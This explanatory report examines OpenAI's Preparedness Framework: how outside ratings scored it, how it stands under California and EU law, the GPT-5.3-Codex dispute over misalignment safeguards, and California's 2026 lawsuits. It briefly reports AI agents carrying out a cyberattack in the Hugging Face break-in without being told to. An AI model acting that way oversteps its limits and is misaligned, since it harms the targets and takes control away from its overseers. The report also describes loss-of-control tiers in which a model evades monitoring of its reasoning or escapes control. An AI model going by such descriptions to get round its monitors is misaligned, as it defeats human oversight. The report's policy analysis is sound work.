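Two of the zeros are evidence that the revision loosened the framework. One is for regular testing, where OpenAI's 2023 promise to retest a model as its effective computing power grew would presumably have earned some credit. The other is for finding new kinds of risk, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the 2023 version included a dedicated effort to do this.

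The lost credit could have changed the ranking. Testing frequency counts for 1.25 per cent of the total, so full marks would have added 1.25 points to OpenAI's score, roughly Anthropic's lead. The search for unknown risks counts for another 5 per cent.

Other scores suggest that the revision tightened the framework. OpenAI scored higher than any other company on measures against losing control of a model, though it got only 30 per cent. Much of that credit came from the detailed claims about misalignment that OpenAI added in 2025. Someone would have to score the 2023 text by the same method to find out whether the total rose or fell. SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, aren't a fair comparison because they were also based on system cards and published research.

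The scores have other limits. The researchers judged what each company had written, so a company could score well even if its committee never challenged anyone. They also chose the weight of each criterion, and different weights could easily reverse a one-point gap. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24 per cent.

Ratings based on more than a company's written framework can differ greatly from ratings of the framework alone. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind higher than Meta. It uses 33 indicators of a company's safety practices, many of them unrelated to its framework.

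### Why careful readers disagree

Observers reached different verdicts on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) from the same rules. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having a group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to leadership. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* emphasises that the group can't block a release. Both are right about the text, and Stelling and colleagues also made the second point when they separately scored the group's ability to challenge management at 50 per cent.

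Observers also judged the framework by different standards. Adler criticised OpenAI's testing because the company had previously promised more. The SaferAI researchers compared the framework with established risk management, and gave OpenAI 90 per cent for describing several ways to bring out a model's full abilities. thezvi rejected comparisons with competitors, writing that "reality does not grade on a curve". He asked whether the safeguards would work against a very capable model, a test that even an industry leader could fail.

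Stelling and colleagues suggest that flexible wording may be appropriate if a company uses its framework mainly to improve its own methods, but is a serious weakness if outsiders are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to account. They think current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose.

Some of the disagreement is about trust in OpenAI, so readers who accept the same criticisms of the text could still differ greatly in how worried they are. Stein-Perlman expected the company to do whatever its leaders wanted, and doubted that the SAG or the board would object successfully. thezvi had no confidence that leadership would listen if the safety staff raised the alarm. He also doubted the board's power over Sam Altman, citing its failed attempt to remove him in 2023.

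Observers agree more about the text itself. The two commentators and both studies note that OpenAI's leaders can make the final decision against the SAG's advice. Stein-Perlman and the SaferAI researchers agree that outsiders can't tell how much risk OpenAI would accept. Several critics, including Adler, Bogen and thezvi, were glad that OpenAI had published its approach.

OpenAI's own statements answer some of the criticism. OpenAI responds to the complaint that the framework covers too few risks by saying that the framework is only one part of its "safety stack". It openly acknowledges the power of its leaders, and thezvi gives it credit for admitting this. It also says it would keep its safeguards stronger than its competitors'. Goldman and Kahn quote no direct reply from OpenAI to the critics in their article.

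## Is OpenAI bound by the text, and who settles what it means?

Laws in California and the European Union now require OpenAI to have a safety framework and follow it. But since May 2026, OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, and that document leaves out some of the Preparedness Framework's firmest promises. OpenAI itself interprets the Preparedness Framework, and as of early December 2026 no regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on what it means.

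### A policy OpenAI can change

The 2025 framework began as a voluntary policy. Leadership can amend it after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI didn't promise to announce amendments in advance or explain them.

OpenAI also set out a procedure for only one kind of unclear wording. If there is doubt about whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. Any other question of meaning is left to the SAG and leadership, because they apply the rules.

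Before 2026, a company that broke a policy like this risked little more than its reputation. For example, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI broke its August 2025 safety policy soon after publishing it, by releasing a coding model.

### What the law added

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes and stick to it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also bans misleading statements about whether they have complied. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Anyone else who thinks OpenAI has broken its framework can complain to the Attorney General but can't sue under this law.

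OpenAI still writes most of the rules it has to follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, called the law a low floor. He said a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. One way to meet these duties is to follow the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies write and follow a safety and security framework. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

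Neither law was written mainly with training accidents in mind. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in California's law when it didn't trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb the costs as easily.

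### The document that carries legal weight

The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. In the EU, the same document is the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework. This implies that a fuller European version exists, so the Commission may hold OpenAI to a text the public can't read.

OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The legal document applies parts of that approach to specific regulations, using the same kinds of automated tests, much the same capability thresholds and the same advisory group.

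In some ways the legal document goes further. It has three tiers for "loss of control", while the Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for a model that evades human control, except through self-improvement. At the second tier, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

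The rules for changing the legal document are also stricter. OpenAI must present material changes to the board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. It must then publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

However, the legal document covers fewer situations than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. It also depends on computing power thresholds set by law, so a dangerous model trained with less could fall outside it but still come under the framework.

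It also omits the rule on halting development at the Critical level. Instead, OpenAI may approve further development if it judges for itself that the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels".

There is a reasonable case for having two documents. If OpenAI could be fined for breaking any promise it made, its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. A separate policy lets it try stricter rules, though the Attorney General can't directly enforce some of them.

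The two documents may not be completely separate. OpenAI wrote that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. A regulator could argue that this makes at least those details binding.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, before the legal document existed, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework and therefore California law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put in place the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at that level.

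OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model was High in cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out long tasks without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

It is uncertain whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework at the time. Nolan and the Midas Project treated it as binding, and in the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the text but not its legal status.

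Four passages of the framework bear on the dispute:

| Subject of the passage | What OpenAI wrote | Reading it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk at High in cybersecurity | A model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| The safeguards required at High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
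| The response to long-range autonomy | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any Tracked Category | The Midas Project's |
| How to show that the safeguards are good enough | OpenAI can use tests showing that the model can't act autonomously | The Midas Project's |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a safeguard is meant to address a risk, and the framework describes this risk as a combination of two abilities. But the third passage already covers models with both abilities. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to those models, it would add little beyond turning a "potential response" into a firm requirement.

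The fourth passage is the best evidence against OpenAI. It treats a lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the requirement, which suggests that the requirement applies before anyone has established whether the model is autonomous. The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better.

The two readings differ in what OpenAI has to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed a Safeguards Report with good evidence that the model couldn't act alone, or that something else would prevent the harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. If that use was "large-scale", OpenAI probably didn't meet the Midas Project's stricter reading, by its own account.

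The accusation was slightly misdirected. Nolan's article describes the safeguards as missing before the model's release, but the rule in the table covers use inside OpenAI, so any breach would have come from how OpenAI's own staff used the model, whether or not customers had it.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the answer depended on a difficult judgement about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy in the substitute tests, and that its experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attack challenges, which supports that view.

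However, other evidence in the system card suggests that the model could work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work.

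OpenAI rated cybersecurity High as a precaution, but for long-range autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it relied on the lack of a clear demonstration of the ability. If it had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, its own reading of the framework might also have required the safeguards.

### Who settled the question?

So far, only OpenAI has settled what the text means. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous", explained what it had meant and promised to make its meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

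OpenAI announced its interpretation on the day of the release, just when it needed it, and nobody independent reviewed it. In OpenAI's defense, ambiguity is normal in a new policy, and the company did disclose how it read the text. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "evading the rules" and criticizes companies for writing the standards by which they are judged. OpenAI had still not published the clearer version by early December, so the disputed wording remained in place.

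The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The same safeguards were at issue again after the Hugging Face break-in, when safety experts questioned whether OpenAI had complied with its framework, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's February argument would be much harder to make about the agents involved, because they carried out a real cyberattack without being told to.

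### The lawsuits

In response to the break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance and is also suing under the Unfair Competition Law, an older consumer protection law that covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

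The second claim matters for the Preparedness Framework because a voluntary promise can still mislead people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agreed, OpenAI could face consequences for misdescribing its safety practices even where no AI law required those practices.

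OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

Private groups have filed a similar suit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations four days before the state's suit, seeks court orders against OpenAI and four other developers. Under this law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, which could be difficult for advocacy groups.

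Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when he cleared the company's restructuring. The binding agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Part of OpenAI's internal oversight therefore has a legal basis outside the framework.

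### What an outsider can enforce

The table shows the status of some of OpenAI's main promises, assuming that California can directly enforce only one of the two documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Promise | Where OpenAI made it | Can an outsider enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test covered models before release | Both frameworks | Yes |
| Publish material changes to the legal document, with reasons, within 30 days | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes |
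| Don't release a model if too much risk remains | Both frameworks, in different words | In principle, but OpenAI decides how much is too much |
| Have a committee review each model's safety | 2025 agreement with California | Yes, by the Attorney General |
| Halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Not directly |
| Have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | Preparedness Framework | Not directly |
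| Publish summaries of outside security audits | Preparedness Framework | Not directly |
| Stay more protective than a competitor when relaxing safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Not directly |

The most likely legal challenge over the last four promises is a claim that OpenAI misled the public by saying it would keep them. OpenAI could avoid such a claim in future by openly amending the policy before departing from it.

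Enforceable promises are also easier to prove broken when they require a specific action. A regulator could prove fairly easily that OpenAI skipped a test or missed the 30-day deadline, but would have much more trouble proving that OpenAI accepted too much risk, because it has never said how much risk it considers acceptable.
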